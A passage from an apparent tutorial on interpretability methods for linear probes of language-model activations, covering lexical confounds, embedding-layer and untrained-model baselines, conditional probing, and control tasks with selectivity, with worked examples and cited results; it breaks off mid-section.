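In the same study, word statistics clearly outperformed activations at identifying what a text was about. For each of 136 mathematical concepts, Gangloff computed a difference-of-means direction and used it to pick out texts about that concept. The average AUROC was 0.72 to 0.79 over most of the layers with last-token activations, and 0.98 with word statistics. This task therefore gives no evidence that the models represent more than vocabulary, although the truth probe's results in two of them do.

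Equal scores don't prove that the two classifiers use the same cues, either. Suppose that a probe and a word-count classifier each label 360 of 400 reviews correctly, so each makes 40 errors. About four of these will coincide if the errors are unrelated, and most will if the classifiers rely on the same cues. Comparing errors review by review is more informative than comparing totals, although some shared errors may occur because the reviews are ambiguous or mislabelled. In Gangloff's data, rankings of texts by last-token activations and by word statistics had a correlation of only 0.19 to 0.27.

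If word counts alone separate the reviews perfectly, a probe can at best tie with them, even if it detects a genuine representation of opinion. Near-ties are common with harmful prompts, where *False Sense of Security* found that simple word-count classifiers matched the probes.

Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, compared probes with text classifiers both near the ceiling and well below it. On a broad mix of harmful and harmless requests, the text classifiers had an AUROC of 0.976 to 0.987, and probes on five models had 0.996 to 0.999. When Schwarz applied both, unchanged, to pairs of harmful and legitimate requests on the same topic, the probes fell to 0.701 to 0.860 and the text classifiers to 0.535 to 0.567. The probes' lead grew from about 0.02 at most to at least 0.13.

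But the text classifiers may have done badly only because they had learned the wrong vocabulary. After training on matched pairs, their scores rose to between 0.865 and 0.955, and adding activations gave no measurable improvement. So the harmful and legitimate requests did differ in wording, but not in the words that distinguished them in the broad mix. A researcher who tests a transferred probe on new data should also train a text classifier on that data.

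A probe may score higher than a text-only classifier because it has richer surface features. Unlike a word-count classifier, it can extend what it learned about "breakfast" to "brunch", and at a later layer it can also use word order and layout. A small baseline is even easier to beat. In *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models*, 46 linguistic features beat a 46-word baseline in all 27 classification settings. The paper warns that, because the baseline is so small, this result does not show that lexical information is unimportant.

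Tsatsos found signs that probes for harmful requests detect a surface feature richer than any single word. On XSTest, the probes scored 0.878 to 0.931, against 0.728 for the best text classifier. Their lead shrank from 0.15–0.20 to 0.03–0.20 on requests from another collection, OR-Bench. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29 to 42% of the harmless requests that sound dangerous, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions. Part of their lead on XSTest may therefore have come from sensitivity to a dangerous tone rather than to harmfulness. Tsatsos recommends running the text-only baseline on at least one dataset that the probe was not trained on.

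### Words that belong to the concept

A telltale word is not always a confound. "Rude" has a lot to do with disapproval, unlike "breakfast", which has nothing to do with approval. Similarly, insults are part of what makes a message toxic, so it is reasonable for a classifier to use them to detect toxicity. If the researcher removes all such words from the test, the remaining examples may be odd cases on which even a good detector does badly.

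Toxicity scores depend heavily on specific words. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), slurs and keywords let a word-count classifier score 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and jailbreaking. On a toxicity test with matched vocabulary, its score fell to 0.706, while an activation-based method's score fell from 0.951 to 0.852.

The objection is sound if the question is whether the probe is a useful detector. On an internet forum where toxic messages nearly always contain insults, a lexical probe may be good enough, though a word-count classifier would use less compute and would not need a language model. But a lexical probe's success is still no evidence about the model's computation, because the probe can identify an insult from its embedding alone. This is true whether insults predict the label because of what toxicity is or because of how someone collected the data.

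Offensive words and toxicity can often occur separately. A moderator may quote an insult to condemn it, and a message can be cruel without containing an offensive word. A probe for insults and a probe for toxicity classify such messages differently, so the 0.852 on matched vocabulary matters more than the 0.951 for a claim about what the model represents, even if the forum's owner would care more about the higher figure.

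## Probing the embedding layer

A researcher can train the same probe at layer 0, on embeddings that no attention or feed-forward network has processed yet. This is quicker than building a text-only baseline, which requires choosing features and tuning. If the probe's accuracy is already close to its maximum at layer 0, the label was available in the words, and the later layers did not have to compute it.

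With mean pooling, a probe at layer 0 can only use word counts, so it is also a text-only classifier. It can still label words that were not in its training data if their embeddings are similar to those of words that were.

Researchers usually run the check as part of a depth profile, which plots probe accuracy at each layer. A curve that starts at 100% and stays there gives no evidence about whether the model computes the concept, because accuracy has no room to rise.

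### Two perfect probes on Gemma 3 1B

In *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, Leung (2026) compared two versions of a sentiment task on Gemma 3 1B. For both versions, Leung used mean pooling and trained a separate logistic regression on the embedding layer and each of the 26 layers above it.

In the first version, the prompts were fixed templates with a positive or a negative adjective. There were 144 training prompts and 48 held-out ones, and no sentiment word appeared in both groups. Held-out accuracy was 1.000 at layer 0 and stayed there through most of the model, then dipped to about 0.96–0.98 in the deepest layers.

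Perfect accuracy on unseen words is weak evidence that the model has a concept of sentiment. Words like "glorious" and "wonderful" have neighbouring embeddings, so a probe that has learned to label one will label the other correctly too. The model learned this similarity in training, so it is a kind of knowledge, but each word's embedding is fixed, and the model can look it up without processing the rest of the prompt.

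In the second version, negation reverses the effect of the adjective. "Wonderful" and "not terrible" are positive, while "terrible" and "not wonderful" are negative. The label is therefore an exclusive or (XOR) of two features: a prompt is negative if exactly one of the two holds, a negative adjective or the word "not". Leung trained on 192 prompts and tested on 64:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
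|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.500 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.000 |

Accuracy then stayed at the ceiling. Both probes reach 100%, but only the second curve shows that the model's layers contributed something.

These experiments are very small. Random guessing on 64 prompts would get between 24 and 40 right about 95% of the time, so the scores at layers 1 and 3 are consistent with chance. A perfect score is consistent with a true error rate of up to 4.6% on 64 prompts and up to 6% on 48. These bounds are optimistic because they assume the prompts are independent, and prompts built from shared templates are not. The difference between 1.000 and 0.500 at layer 0 is far too large to be due to chance, but chance may well have determined the exact layer at which the second curve reaches its ceiling.

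Leung also trained probes on shuffled labels and subtracted their accuracy from the real one. For plain sentiment, the difference reached 0.73, so this control gave no warning about a probe that needed nothing but the embedding table. (It also implies that the shuffled-label probe was right only about 27% of the time, well below guessing, which is another sign of how few independent prompts there were.)

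The curve shows where this probe can read the combined label. Leung does not claim that the model computes negation at layer 8. Finding the components that produce the label would take interventions on the activations.

### Why no sum over words can solve the negation task

It is possible to prove that a mean-pooled probe at layer 0 cannot label all of Leung's negated prompts correctly. For a prompt of n tokens, its score is

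(1/n) × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_n) + b

where s_t is the probe's score for the embedding of token t. Multiplying by n doesn't change the sign, so the prompt counts as positive exactly when

(s₁ + b) + (s₂ + b) + … + (s_n + b) > 0

Each token now contributes a fixed number, r = s + b, and the average has become a sum. This step is needed because "not" makes a prompt one token longer, so dividing by n might seem to give the probe extra power.

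Now take the four prompts "The food was good", "The food was not bad", "The food was bad" and "The food was not good". Let F be the total contribution of "The food was". A correct probe has to satisfy

- F + r_good > 0
- F + r_not + r_bad > 0
- F + r_bad < 0
- F + r_not + r_good < 0

Adding the two positive inequalities gives 2F + r_good + r_bad + r_not > 0, and adding the two negative ones shows that the same sum is less than 0. They can't both be true, so no choice of weights works. The argument doesn't depend on the embeddings or on how many dimensions they have, so it also applies to a word-count classifier.

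The proof rules out only a perfect score. A sum over words can still get three of the four prompts right, for instance by giving "good" a positive contribution and everything else a large enough negative one, which yields 75% accuracy if the four combinations are equally common. With that balance, logistic regression normally ends up near 50%, because each word is about equally frequent in both classes and the probe has almost nothing to learn from.

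If a later layer held the adjective's polarity and the presence of "not" as two separate features, a linear probe could still reach 75% accuracy by labeling three of the four combinations correctly. Layer 5, with an accuracy of 0.88, is therefore the first layer on Leung's curve where the result clearly requires a combination of the two.

The proof does not extend to classifiers that count pairs of adjacent words, which can give "not good" its own weight. Chance accuracy at layer 0 therefore rules out single words as the source of the label, but not short phrases.

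### What the last token hides

If the probe reads only the last token, this check can detect only confounds in that token itself, because at layer 0 the last token's activation contains no information about the rest of the prompt. If every prompt ends in a full stop, for example, all the activations are identical, and any probe has to give every prompt the same label. It will then score 50% on a balanced set even if "breakfast" appears in every positive review.

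In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) set out to build probes for abstract concepts such as ambition, and they took care to avoid giveaways in the wording. They collected passages of one to three sentences from old books and had GPT-4o imitate the structure of each passage twice, once with ambition and once without. In one pair, the ambitious passage is "'I aim to reach a million followers this year,' announced Jake confidently," and the other is "'I need the followers to see this,' posted Sarah with certainty." A separately prompted classifier checked the labels, and they kept only pairs with opposite labels, which left 11,854 examples for ambition.

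In Llama-3-8B, a linear probe on the last token was close to 50% accurate at layer 0, 81% at layer 1, 91% at layer 15 and 92% at layer 32. When the researchers averaged the embeddings of all the tokens instead, accuracy at layer 0 was 87%, a result they compare to that of a bag-of-words model. Word counts can therefore achieve most of the last-token probe's accuracy at layer 32, and its jump at layer 1 may just show attention carrying words to the final position rather than the model building up a concept.

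A researcher should therefore use mean pooling at layer 0 even if the main probe reads only the last token.

Abdelwahab and colleagues use a second experiment to argue that the models do represent more than a bag of words. They generated 50 stories of 32 sentences each, in which ambition appears only in the two sentences that link the paragraphs. At layer 13, the last-token probe's average output across the stories rose above 0.5 in those two sentences and fell again afterwards. A probe on the running average of all activations did not show this pattern.

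This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a running average over hundreds of tokens dilutes any brief signal, whether it comes from words or from meaning. Attention can favour recent words, so the score of a last-token probe that only detected ambitious vocabulary could also rise and fall in the right places. Averaging only the current sentence's embeddings would be a fairer comparison.

### What can make a curve rise

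If accuracy under mean pooling is at chance at layer 0 and rises steadily in later layers, single words do not explain the label, but the probe may still not be detecting the concept.

Part of the rise can be an artefact of scale. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, found that activations in the model OLMo-2 1B grow about eightfold from early to late layers. The same added noise was therefore smaller relative to the activations in deep layers, which made those layers seem much more resistant to noise than they were. A fixed penalty on large weights can cause a similar problem, because it restricts the probe more in early layers, where smaller activations require larger weights to separate. Rescaling the activations at each layer to a common size before fitting the probe avoids this.

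The curve also may not rise steadily. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) subtracts the layer-0 score from the score at every later layer, so its curves show only the change. In Gemma-2-2B, the curve for reasoning fell below zero between layers 6 and 14 and recovered at layer 15. The paper suggests that combining several facts takes deeper processing, which temporarily pushes the activations towards factual recall. A simpler explanation may be that individual words are also hardest to read in the middle layers of many models. For this reason, *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* warns against treating depth as a smooth progression from words to meaning.

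Later layers can also represent features unrelated to the concept, such as word order, set phrases, the position of a heading or the number of answer options. A mean-pooled probe cannot detect any of these directly at layer 0. For example, the accuracy of Sahoo and colleagues' probe for types of reasoning rises with depth, although its labels coincide with the source benchmarks.

#### XORs of unrelated features

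Leung's second label raises a further problem, because it is an XOR of two features that can each be read from a single word. Marks (2024) observed that language models commonly have directions from which a linear probe can read the XOR of two input features. If this were true of every pair of features, the probe's success on negated sentiment would be much less informative, because a probe might do equally well on a meaningless label, such as whether the adjective is negative XOR whether the prompt mentions Tuesday.

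A model might have such directions because they are useful. "Not" really does reverse the meaning of many words, so combining it with other features could help to predict the next token. But they could also be by-products. With features a and b that are each 0 or 1,

a XOR b = a + b − 2 × (a AND b)

so a linear probe can construct the XOR as soon as it can read a, b and their AND separately. Feed-forward networks have good reasons to compute ANDs, for instance to recognise "New" followed by "York". Signals for many other combinations could arise along the way, even if the model never uses them.

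These XORs would also affect how well probes generalise. Suppose a researcher trains a sentiment probe only on prompts without "not". On those prompts, "the adjective is negative" and "the adjective is negative XOR the prompt contains 'not'" always have the same truth value, so the training data cannot distinguish them. On negated prompts, their truth values are always opposite. If both were equally prominent in the activations, the probe would learn a mixture of the two and might do no better than chance on negated prompts. The same would apply to every feature that was constant in the training data, and a researcher could never vary them all.

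Since probes often transfer to new data, at least in part, something must favour the simpler feature. *Compressed Computation* (2025) offers an explanation based on a toy network for computing the AND of pairs of inputs. Its neurons fall into groups, and both a single input and the XOR of two inputs are linear combinations of the groups' outputs. For the single input, the weights are 4, −4, 8/3 and −8/3. For the XOR, they are 0, 20/3, 20/3 and −40/3. The usual penalty limits the sum of the squared weights, which is almost six times as large for the XOR. A penalised probe will therefore tend to learn the single input when both fit the training data.

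*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* also gives evidence that linear probes can't read every combination. It tested Pythia models on a task that depends on agreement between tokens, and probes that could also multiply two weighted sums scored 16.8 to 20.0 AUROC points higher than linear ones. The linear probes must have missed much of the combined information.

A sudden rise in probe accuracy sometimes does mark a computation. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) studied small transformers that learned a rule in which each new cell in a row is the XOR of three neighbouring cells. After the first layer, probes could partly read the neighbours but were at chance on the XOR. After the second layer, they read the XOR with 98.4% accuracy. Disabling the second layer lowered the models' own accuracy by 100%. This result is more convincing than a depth profile alone because the models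 had learned to output the XOR, and because the intervention confirmed that the second layer was necessary.

For a language model, a researcher can at least compare the real label with a meaningless one of the same form. Leung could add a mention of Tuesday to half of the prompts of each type, then train a second set of probes to predict the XOR of whether the prompt mentions Tuesday and the adjective's polarity. If their accuracy rose as early and as high as that of the original probes, the original rise would be little evidence about sentiment. Leung's shuffled labels do not test this, because they do not depend on the words in the prompts.

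#### Transfer to new constructions

Besides examining the curve, researchers can test the probe on a different kind of sentence. Reblitz-Richardson did this with 200 pairs of sentences about morality, such as "She lied to her parents to protect her younger brother today" and the same sentence with "humiliate" in place of "protect". The action stays the same within a pair, and whether it is moral depends on one or two fairly mild words. A word-count classifier scored 0.63 on held-out pairs, so some of the labels can be predicted from these words.

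The pairs are of four types, depending on whether they vary the motive, the target, the consequence or the roles. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on three types and tested them on the fourth, which shares almost none of the decisive words with the others. The probes still separated the two sides, which they could not have done if they had depended on the identity of particular words.

But it doesn't rule out the explanation for Leung's first result. The embeddings of "humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty" may well have something in common that those of "protect", "safe" and "innocent" lack. A word-count baseline cannot use such similarities, so the comparison should also include a mean-pooled probe at layer 0, evaluated on the same transfer test.

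### Untrained models as a baseline

A probe at layer 0 shows what the words provide, but later layers also mix the words of the prompt together. To find out how much this mixing achieves without training, researchers repeat the experiment on a copy of the model with random weights. Probes on this copy can still do better than guessing, because the same word gets the same vector every time and random layers preserve some of the differences between inputs. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), which looked for readable features in individual entries of the activations, reports average scores of 0.60 to 0.68 for three untrained models and 0.76 to 0.84 for the trained ones, where guessing would give 0.50.

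*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a statistical test. (Its title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a faulty analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish.) The researcher randomises the model B times, trains a probe on each copy, and counts how many of these probes score at least as high as the one on the real model. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random models that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

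With 20 random models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 is the fewest models that can give a p-value below 0.05.

The paper applied the test to averaged activations from BERT, using 100 random copies and 1,000 film reviews labelled by sentiment. At every layer, the trained model's probe did far better than guessing but not significantly better than the probes on random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed the test. The other layers can still contain information about parts of speech, since much of it is available from the words and survives random processing. Comparing a probe with guessing therefore credits the model with information that was already in its input.

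The result depends on what the researcher randomises. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) uses separate randomised models with and without the trained embeddings. On Leung's first task, a probe should be at chance on unseen adjectives when the embeddings are random, because "glorious" and "wonderful" are no closer than any other two words. With the trained embeddings and random layers above them, it should still do well. A large gap between the two baselines would show that the probe depends on similarities between word vectors.

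*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tested whether Pythia-160m represents the location of places by comparing it with a version that kept the trained embeddings but had random layers. Probes predicted latitude and longitude from the averaged activations of a place's name. At layer 0, they already explained about 45% of the variance. This fell to about 38% by the end of the model with random layers and rose slightly with trained ones. The trained model was clearly ahead in the final layers, but readers who saw only its final score would have credited the layers with information that was mostly in the embedding table.

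Beating an untrained model is still a weak test. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) compared prompts in which a Python construct such as "for" does its usual job with prompts in which the same token appears elsewhere, for instance in a comment or a string. The probe read the activation at that token, and because both kinds of prompt contained it, the token's identity could hardly reveal the answer. Median accuracy over 164 such constructs was 0.653 in an untrained copy of OpenCoder-1.5B and 0.998 at the first trained checkpoint.

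The comparison shows that training made the distinction much more readable. It doesn't show which cue the model uses, because the text around the token differs too. A comment begins with a comment marker and a string with a quotation mark, and a trained model may be much better than a random one at carrying information about these marks to the token "for".

### Conditional probing

Subtracting the score at layer 0 from the score at a later layer can also be misleading, because the probes at the two layers may get different prompts right. Imagine 100 hotel reviews, of which 80 are plain and 20 contain negations that make word counts misleading. A probe at layer 0 labels all the plain reviews correctly and half of the others by chance, so it scores 90%. Suppose a later layer contains information only about the negated reviews. A probe there labels those 20 correctly and half of the other 80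 by chance, so it scores 60%. The difference is −30 points, even though the later layer has the information that layer 0 lacks.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this problem by giving the probe both layers at once. Let B be the embedding-layer vector, φ(X) the vector from the later layer for the input X, and [B; φ(X)] the two joined end to end. They train one probe on the joined vector and another on B followed by zeros, and report the difference in performance:

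Perf([B; φ(X)]) − Perf([B; 0])

The zeros only keep the two inputs the same length. In the example, the joint probe's accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the later layer can add at most 10 points.

If performance is the average log-probability that the probe gives to the correct label, this difference estimates an amount of information:

I_V(φ(X) → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, φ(X))

Y is the label, and V is the family of allowed probes, such as all linear probes. H_V is the uncertainty about the label that remains when using the best probe in V. Unlike ordinary mutual information, V-information can increase from layer to layer, because it includes only the information that a probe in V can extract.

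Hewitt and colleagues found that conditioning on the embeddings can change the shape of a depth profile. ELMo, a language model from 2018, has an embedding layer and two further layers. For parts of speech, subtraction gave 0.20 bits at the first of those two layers and 0.16 bits at the second, which suggests that the information fades. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent loss was in information that the embeddings already contained. In RoBERTa, a later model with twelve layers above the embeddings, part-of-speech information that was absent from the embeddings also lasted into much deeper layers. For sentiment, with averaged activations, conditioning made almost no difference in either model.

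The choice of B matters as much here as in the simple check. A researcher who probes the last token should still use the average of all the embeddings as B. If B were only the embedding of the final full stop, information from the other words in the prompt would be attributed to the later layer. The joined vector also has twice as many entries, so a probe trained on it can overfit more easily, and the penalty needs to be tuned separately for each probe.

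Conditional probing cannot help with a dataset like Leung's first one. If a probe on B is already right every time, almost no uncertainty remains, so the difference is close to zero at every layer, whatever the model computes. If layer 0 does leave some uncertainty, a positive difference means only that the later layer contributes something beyond single words, which may still be a phrase or a layout cue. B can be any baseline, so the researcher can add word-pair counts and layout measurements to it, and the difference then excludes the information in those features too.

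## Control tasks and selectivity

Unlike text-only baselines and conditional probing, which change the classifier's input, a control task keeps the activations and changes the labels. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on labels that have nothing to do with the concept, so its accuracy must come from something else. Hewitt and Liang devised the method for tasks that label single words, and it needs some redesign to be useful for whole prompts. The version that many recent papers use cannot detect a lexical confound.

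### A random label for every word

Hewitt and Liang's main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe assigns one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb, to each word of a text. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word in the vocabulary and gave that tag to all the word's occurrences. They drew the tags with roughly the same frequencies as in the real data, so that guessing would work about equally well on both tasks. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

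Each word gets a random control label, which stays the same wherever the word appears. If "book" is labelled an adverb in the training sentences, it is also labelled an adverb in the test sentences. A probe can therefore score well by memorising the label for each word, which it could also have done on the real task.

As a small example, suppose a probe is trained on "Guests book the room" and "The staff read the book", then tested on "The staff book the pool" and "Guests read the book". The real task is to label each word except "the" as a noun or a verb. In the control task, a coin toss for each word decides its label. Suppose the tosses make "book" and "staff" nouns, and "guests", "room" and "read" verbs. "Pool" also gets a random label, but it does not occur in training.

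Now compare two imaginary probes. A lookup probe ignores context and returns each word's training label. On the control task, it labels five of the six test words correctly and has an even chance of getting "pool" right. On the real task, it gets "staff", "guests" and "read" right, and also "pool" if it guesses the label that was more common in training. But "book" appears once as a verb and once as a noun in both training and test, so the lookup probe must get one of its two test uses wrong.

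A grammar probe detects only a word's role in the sentence and cannot distinguish one noun from another. It makes no errors on the real task. In the control task, two of the four training nouns are labeled "noun" and two are labeled "verb", and one of the two verbs has each label. The grammar probe can do no better than chance there, because a word's role does not predict its label.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
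|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 5/6 = 83% | 5.5/6 = 92% | −8 points |
| Grammar | 6/6 = 100% | 3/6 = 50% | 50 points |

The lookup probe's 92% is the highest accuracy one can expect on this control task, because nothing in the training data helps with "pool". Pimentel and colleagues give the general formula. If u is the share of test words that did not occur in training and m is the share that a classifier gets right by always guessing the commonest label, the ceiling is

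1 − u × (1 − m)

which here is 1 − 1/6 × 1/2 = 92%. Researchers should calculate this figure before they interpret a low control score. If the split keeps every test word out of the training data, the ceiling is no better than guessing, and the control cannot reveal any memorising.

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), which followed two Pythia models through training, ran into this limit. On tasks about short word sequences, its control probe could not predict labels for unseen types, and selectivity was higher than the real probe's score, which is possible only if the control score was below zero. The study also found negative selectivity throughout training for two properties of a word's place in the sentence's grammatical structure, and it advises caution in interpreting such results. As the lookup probe shows, negative selectivity can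 simply mean that memorising words is easier than the real task.

Other recent studies of parts of speech use the same design, including *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) and *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026), which also trained probes on the embedding layer for comparison.

### The original results on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang tested ELMo, the 2018 language model with two layers above its embeddings. The results are now of mainly historical interest, but they show clearly what selectivity measures. These are the percentages for part-of-speech tagging from the first of the two layers:

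| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 directions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

A probe with a hidden layer is a small neural network, so it can combine entries of the activation in ways that a weighted sum cannot. It beat the linear probe by only 0.1 points on the real task but by 21.6 points on the control task. A reader could not tell from the real-task scores alone that it was so much better at memorising.

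Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units made memorising harder and barely reduced accuracy on the real task. Penalising large weights could also help. So could using less training data, presumably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than thousands of separate words. Dropout, which randomly switches off inputs and units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, but it did not reliably raise selectivity. Stopping training early had little effect on tagging either.

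In a harder task, the probe had to find the word on which each word grammatically depends. The hidden-layer probe scored 92.3% on the real labels and 93.0% on the control labels. A weight penalty raised its selectivity from −0.7 to 6.2 points but lowered its accuracy on the real labels to 90.5%. Training on less data lowered that accuracy much more, so a restriction that suits one task may not suit another.

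Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. The table gives the linear probe's results for tagging. In the untrained version, ELMo's own embeddings pass through a network with random weights:

| Representation | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

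Judged by accuracy, layer 2 is worse than layer 1 and hardly better than the untrained network. But Hewitt and Liang suggest that layer 1 and the untrained network have an advantage because words are easier to identify in them, and knowing the word helps with tagging. To reach almost the same accuracy, a probe on layer 2 would have to rely more on grammatical information that the model has computed.

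This is plausible, but selectivity alone cannot establish it. Layer 2 gains 5.4 points of selectivity because control accuracy falls by 6.0 points while real accuracy falls by 0.6. A layer can therefore have higher selectivity because its words are harder to identify, without representing grammar any better. The control accuracy of 65% also shows that many words were still easy to identify in layer 2, and the probe may have used their identities.

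### Shuffled labels

Many recent papers use the same name for a simpler procedure, in which they shuffle the labels among the examples or draw a new random label for each one. "Book" may then be labeled a noun in one sentence and a verb in the next. Hewitt and Liang point out that such labels have no structure, unlike the strongly structured labels in their own control tasks. Since any probe's held-out accuracy on such labels is close to chance, "selectivity" becomes little more than accuracy on the real task minus chance.

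This check is still worth running, because a score far above chance on shuffled labels may mean that test examples have leaked into the training set or that the measure is easy to satisfy. A control of this general kind exposed such a measure in *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), where a probe for the colours of objects only had to include the right answer among its ten best guesses. The probe succeeded at least 82% of the time in all six models, but the control probe did at least as well in each. There were only about eight colours, so a probe could succeed without any information about the object.

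The random labels need the same frequencies as the real ones. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gave each of 191 questions about images a random letter from A to D, all equally likely, and cites Hewitt and Liang for the method. In the real data, 71 answers were A and only 23 were D. A probe that always answered A would score 37% on the real labels and about 25% on the random ones, so it would have 12 points of selectivity even though it ignores its input. The reported selectivity was above 25 points, so this cannot explain all of it. Shuffling the real labels would have avoided the problem.

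#### Why a lexical probe passes

Assigning labels at random or shuffling them cannot reveal that the probe relies on the word "breakfast". If the researcher gives every hotel review a random label, the word no longer predicts anything, and held-out accuracy falls to 50%. With the real labels, the same probe scores 100%. Its selectivity is therefore 50 points, the most that one can expect with two equally common labels, even though it responds to a single word. Shuffling has the same problem because it breaks the labels' link to the wording as well as to the concept.

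This is how Leung's sentiment probe could have high selectivity at the embedding layer. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) trained probes to decide from the vectors of two country names whether the countries share a border, and they shuffled the labels for the control. Selectivity was between 0.30 and 0.37 for five language models and 0.36 for Word2Vec, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. The selectivity scores could not distinguish a lexical representation from a contextual one, and only the comparison with Word2Vec showed how little the language models added.

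Several papers nevertheless draw a stronger conclusion from shuffling. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that its probe for correctness on medical questions fell from an AUROC of 0.710–0.770 to an average of 0.488 when the labels were random. It infers that the probe detects correctness and "not spurious structure", but a probe that relied on a spurious cue would also have fallen to 0.5. *Where meaning lives* (2026), a study of the psychological properties of words, correctly warns that probes may exploit unrelated lexical properties, and then uses permuted labels to control for them. Suppose the property is concreteness, and concrete words in the sample tend to be short. A probe that detected only length would do well with the real labels and fail with the permuted ones.

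*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) tested its probes with random labels as well as real ones. The probes sorted prompts into three classes by the state of the evidence in them. Across 13 models, accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 with real labels and averaged 0.332 with random ones. The paper concludes that the probes were not "simply separating arbitrary classes". The result supports this conclusion, but the classes may still differ in wording.

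The survey by Barez and colleagues describes control tasks as random labels for inputs and treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property. That inference is too strong for a word-type control, and it is wrong for shuffled labels whenever there is a confound. Their recommendation to report control tasks still makes sense if the report also includes a check on wording. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* ran both kinds of check and added a third, which reduces every activation to 64 random weighted sums to show how much of the score remains when the probe has far fewer numbers to work with.

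### Controls for whole prompts

A prompt contains many words, so a researcher cannot assign it a random label based on a single word type. The researcher can instead build a control from another group the prompt belongs to, such as its template, topic or source.

Suppose the 2,000 hotel reviews come from 20 guest houses with only positive reviews and 20 airport hotels with only negative ones. The researcher tosses a coin for each hotel and uses the result as the label for all its reviews, in both the training and the test set. If the probe scores 95% on these labels, it can recognise individual hotels. It could therefore have predicted the real labels by recognising the hotel, though the control does not prove that it did.

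This design needs a fair number of groups. With only two websites, the coin tosses have four possible outcomes. Two of them give every review the same label, one reproduces the real labels and one reverses them, so none provides a useful control.

A different control keeps the real labels but shuffles them among the reviews of the same hotel, separately in the training and test sets. Each hotel keeps its number of positive reviews, but which reviews are labeled positive is random. In the example, the shuffle changes nothing because all reviews of a hotel have the same label. The probe scores 100% both times, so its selectivity is zero. This is the correct result, because these reviews can't be used to tell whether the probe detects anything besides the hotel. If each guest house had 90% positive reviews and each airport hotel 10%, a classifier that used only the hotel would have an expected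 accuracy of at most 90% on the shuffled labels. If a probe scored 97% on the real labels, at least seven points of its accuracy would come from something other than the hotel.

| Control labels | What high control accuracy indicates | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled among all examples | An error in the procedure or an overly easy measure | A lexical probe passes |
| Random for each word type | The probe can memorise labels for individual words | Suits tasks that label single words |
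| Random for each template, topic, source or position | The probe can identify the group | Needs many groups, which must recur in the test set |
| Shuffled within each group | Group membership predicts the real labels | Covers only the groups that the researcher chose |

Examples that belong together should also receive the same shuffled label. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026), a study of brain-activity recordings, does this in some analyses by drawing one shuffled diagnosis per participant and copying it to all of that person's recordings. Ten paraphrases of one scenario should likewise share a shuffled label, or the control will seem more precise than it is. Shuffled scores can vary a lot when there are few independent units. In one of the paper's analyses, which used one vector per participant, a probe trained to distinguish Alzheimer's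 disease from another dementia scored 0.670. The shuffled scores averaged 0.517 with a standard deviation of 0.106, so the difference was not significant (p = 0.099).

When each input has a sequence of labels, a control task can reassign whole sequences between inputs. *Refit the Probe* (2026) did this with models that track a changing state, such as which brackets are open. Each input received another input's label sequence, which kept the frequency of each label at each position the same. On the bracket task, always guessing the most common label for each position gives an accuracy of 0.2423. The control probes scored between 0.2415 and 0.2432, while the real probes scored 1.000, so position explains very little of the perfect score.

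### Position in a chain of thought

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, show how to choose controls that test a specific suspicion. They had two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answer 9,120 questions from 25 tasks with step-by-step reasoning, and recorded the activation at each token of the reasoning. They then gave the model the same question with an instruction to answer directly, and replaced the activation of the last prompt token with one of the recorded activations. They labelled the recorded activation "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it did not.

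A linear probe predicted this label from the recorded activation. All activations from a question were in the same cross-validation fold, so the probe was never trained on any part of a test question's reasoning. The average AUROC over the tasks was 0.836 for Llama and 0.796 for Qwen.

Activations from early in the reasoning are recovering more often than later ones, however. A probe could do fairly well by working out roughly where in the reasoning an activation came from and predicting the usual outcome for that position. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained control probes for each task and layer on two sets of labels:

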